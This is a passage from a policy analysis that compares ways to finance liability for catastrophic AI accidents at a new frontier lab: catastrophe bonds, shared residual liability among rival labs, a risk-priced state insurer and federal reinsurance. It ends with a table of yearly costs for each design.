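Catastrophe bonds avoid the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) adapts them from hurricanes and earthquakes to AI. Investors put money into a separate company that holds it in safe assets, and the lab pays them a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurs, the money pays for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back. Because the money is set aside in advance, victims don't depend on the lab's solvency.

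The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money each year and want four to six times that on top, so cover would cost 10% to 14% of its amount annually. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, together they could raise $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same price, $2 billion of cover for the new lab alone would cost $200 million to $280 million a year, even more than insurers would charge.

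That cost would vary with the lab's score on an independent index of safety practices. Nobody has built such an index yet, and a lab with no record might score badly for lack of evidence. It is also hard to decide when the bond should pay out. Waiting for a court ruling is accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of resources, is quicker, but the payment may not match the damage. If payment depends on losses across the industry, a careless lab bears less of the cost of its own failures. An AI disaster would probably also bring down technology shares, so investors would want a higher return for the risk of losing on the bond and their other investments at the same time.

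*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* treats a bond that nobody buys as a warning that AI may be more dangerous than developers think. But investors could equally be avoiding an unfamiliar product, in which case a law requiring labs to issue bonds would exclude safe labs along with dangerous ones.

### Making other labs pay the shortfall

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a lab caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from its computing use, model size and AI revenue. He takes the idea from the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

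The lab that causes the harm would normally have to spend everything it has before the others paid, so its own safety incentive doesn't improve. The new pressure comes from its competitors, who now have a reason to check its work, share safety tools with it or insist on audits. Friedman also expects them to form mutual insurers.

This design helps a poor lab enter by charging it little or nothing in advance, but it also gives the other labs a reason to keep it out. Suppose a lab with $500 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $20.5 billion of damage. The other labs would owe the remaining $20 billion, an expected cost of $200 million a year. If $50 million of safety work would halve the chance, paying for it would cut that expected cost by $100 million. If they could persuade a legislature to exclude the lab, they would save the full $200 million and have one less competitor. They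 might therefore ask for a high minimum-asset rule and sincerely defend it on grounds of safety.

Small labs could also be charged for a large lab's accident. If a giant lab caused $100 billion of damage beyond what it could pay, a newcomer with a 1% share would owe $1 billion and go bankrupt. A yearly limit on charges, like the one for nuclear reactors, would prevent this. Friedman also considers letting the other labs pay before the responsible lab runs out of money, if its failure would interrupt important safety work or send its staff to a less careful competitor. A large, well-connected lab could claim that exception most easily, which would weaken the safety incentive for the company whose accidents could be largest.

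A pooled liability scheme depends largely on whether rival labs could supervise one another. A lab can't inspect a competitor's models without its consent, and a newcomer may have good reasons to refuse. The statute would therefore have to appoint an independent inspector. It would also have to define who belongs to the scheme, because a lab just outside it would be protected by the others' money without owing them anything.

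### The state as insurer

For catastrophes that no private fund could cover, Trout proposes a compulsory government programme. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a threshold, and the fee would rise with the computing used, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. In the early decades of nuclear power, the government charged similar fees based only on a reactor's maximum output, which gave owners no reason to operate their reactors more safely. Trout wants the fee to reflect risk. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a developer would owe $2 billion for a run with a 0.2% chance of causing one, and $20 million if the chance were 0.002%.

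The government would estimate those chances from a regular survey of experts, including the labs' own. Each expert would give an estimate and predict what the others would say. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay more for answers that were more common than the group had predicted, which in theory rewards honesty. The fees would help pay for safety research that the labs chose to support, and the public contribution would be larger where more labs gave. Under the usual formula, five labs giving $1 million each would attract $20 million of public money, while one lab giving $5 million would attract none.

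This design does not require a lab to be wealthy, and the government could charge for the risk without adding the cost of private capital. It still has problems for newcomers. A lab could not train a frontier model unless it had taken part in the last survey, so one founded just after a yearly survey might have to wait almost a year. Trout also suggests a discount for labs that have taken part in several surveys, which new labs could not get. And a newcomer's rivals would help estimate its risk. Trout notes that a lab could gain by raising its competitors' fees, and sees this as a protection against labs colluding to keep all fees low. He would have independent experts greatly outnumber the labs, which should limit how much rivals could inflate a newcomer's fee, if the government can find enough experts.

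The government could play a smaller role by paying part of the claims above a certain amount. The United States does this for terrorism, with a yearly limit of $100 billion on the total paid, and Weil suggests a similar scheme for AI. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private policies, an industry-run fund for recurring smaller losses, and federal cover for the rare extreme ones. Public cover would lower premiums for every lab and help the poorest ones most. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and labs would have less reason to fear the largest accidents, unless the government charged them for the protection.

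Under the terrorism programme, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack each year and asks insurers to estimate what they would lose. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the government to do the same for severe AI accidents. This would help with any of these designs, because better estimates could reduce the extra amount insurers charge for uncertainty.

### Comparing the designs

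On these figures, a combination of designs would work best. The new lab would buy a modest first layer of cover, which would grow with its computing, from a pool its rivals didn't control. After an accident, all the labs would share any losses above that layer in proportion to their computing, up to a yearly limit for each lab. Before any accident, the new lab would pay about $15 million to $25 million a year, which it could probably afford. Because it would stand to lose far less than the harm it might cause, most of the pressure for safety would have to come from the insurer's power to inspect the lab and refuse to cover it.

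The table applies each design to the new lab. The figures use the assumptions given above, and several of the products don't yet exist.

| Design | New lab's yearly bill before an accident | Who might be shut out | Who pays for a catastrophe | What still encourages care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million for many AI companies, catastrophes excluded | $300,000–$3 million | small firms that use other companies' models | the lab as far as it can, then victims | very little for the largest risks |
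| $2 billion, own assets or captive allowed | $30 million–$50 million, plus $1.5 billion in reserve | labs without the reserve | mostly the lab itself | the lab's own money, with little outside checking |
| $2 billion, no captives and no pool | no policy available | every lab | nobody, since frontier work stops | not applicable |
| Cover of twice the computing budget | $15 million–$25 million | labs that can't raise the premium | the insurer up to $250 million, then the lab and victims | the insurer's inspections and conditions |
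| $2 billion from a mutual | about $37 million, plus starting capital | labs that the members price out | all members | inspection by peers and shared losses |
| $2 billion from a compulsory insurers' pool | more than in a mutual | labs that can't afford the premium | insurers, and perhaps their other customers | inspection by the pool |
| $2 billion in catastrophe bonds | $200 million–$280 million | labs with little money or no safety record | investors | lower payments for a better safety score |
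| Shared residual liability | little or nothing | labs that richer rivals lobby to exclude | the lab, then its rivals | monitoring by rivals |
| State insurer with risk-based fees | $20 million for a run with a 0.002% chance of a $1 trillion disaster | labs that missed the survey or can't pay the fee | taxpayers, helped by the fees | a lower fee for a safer run |
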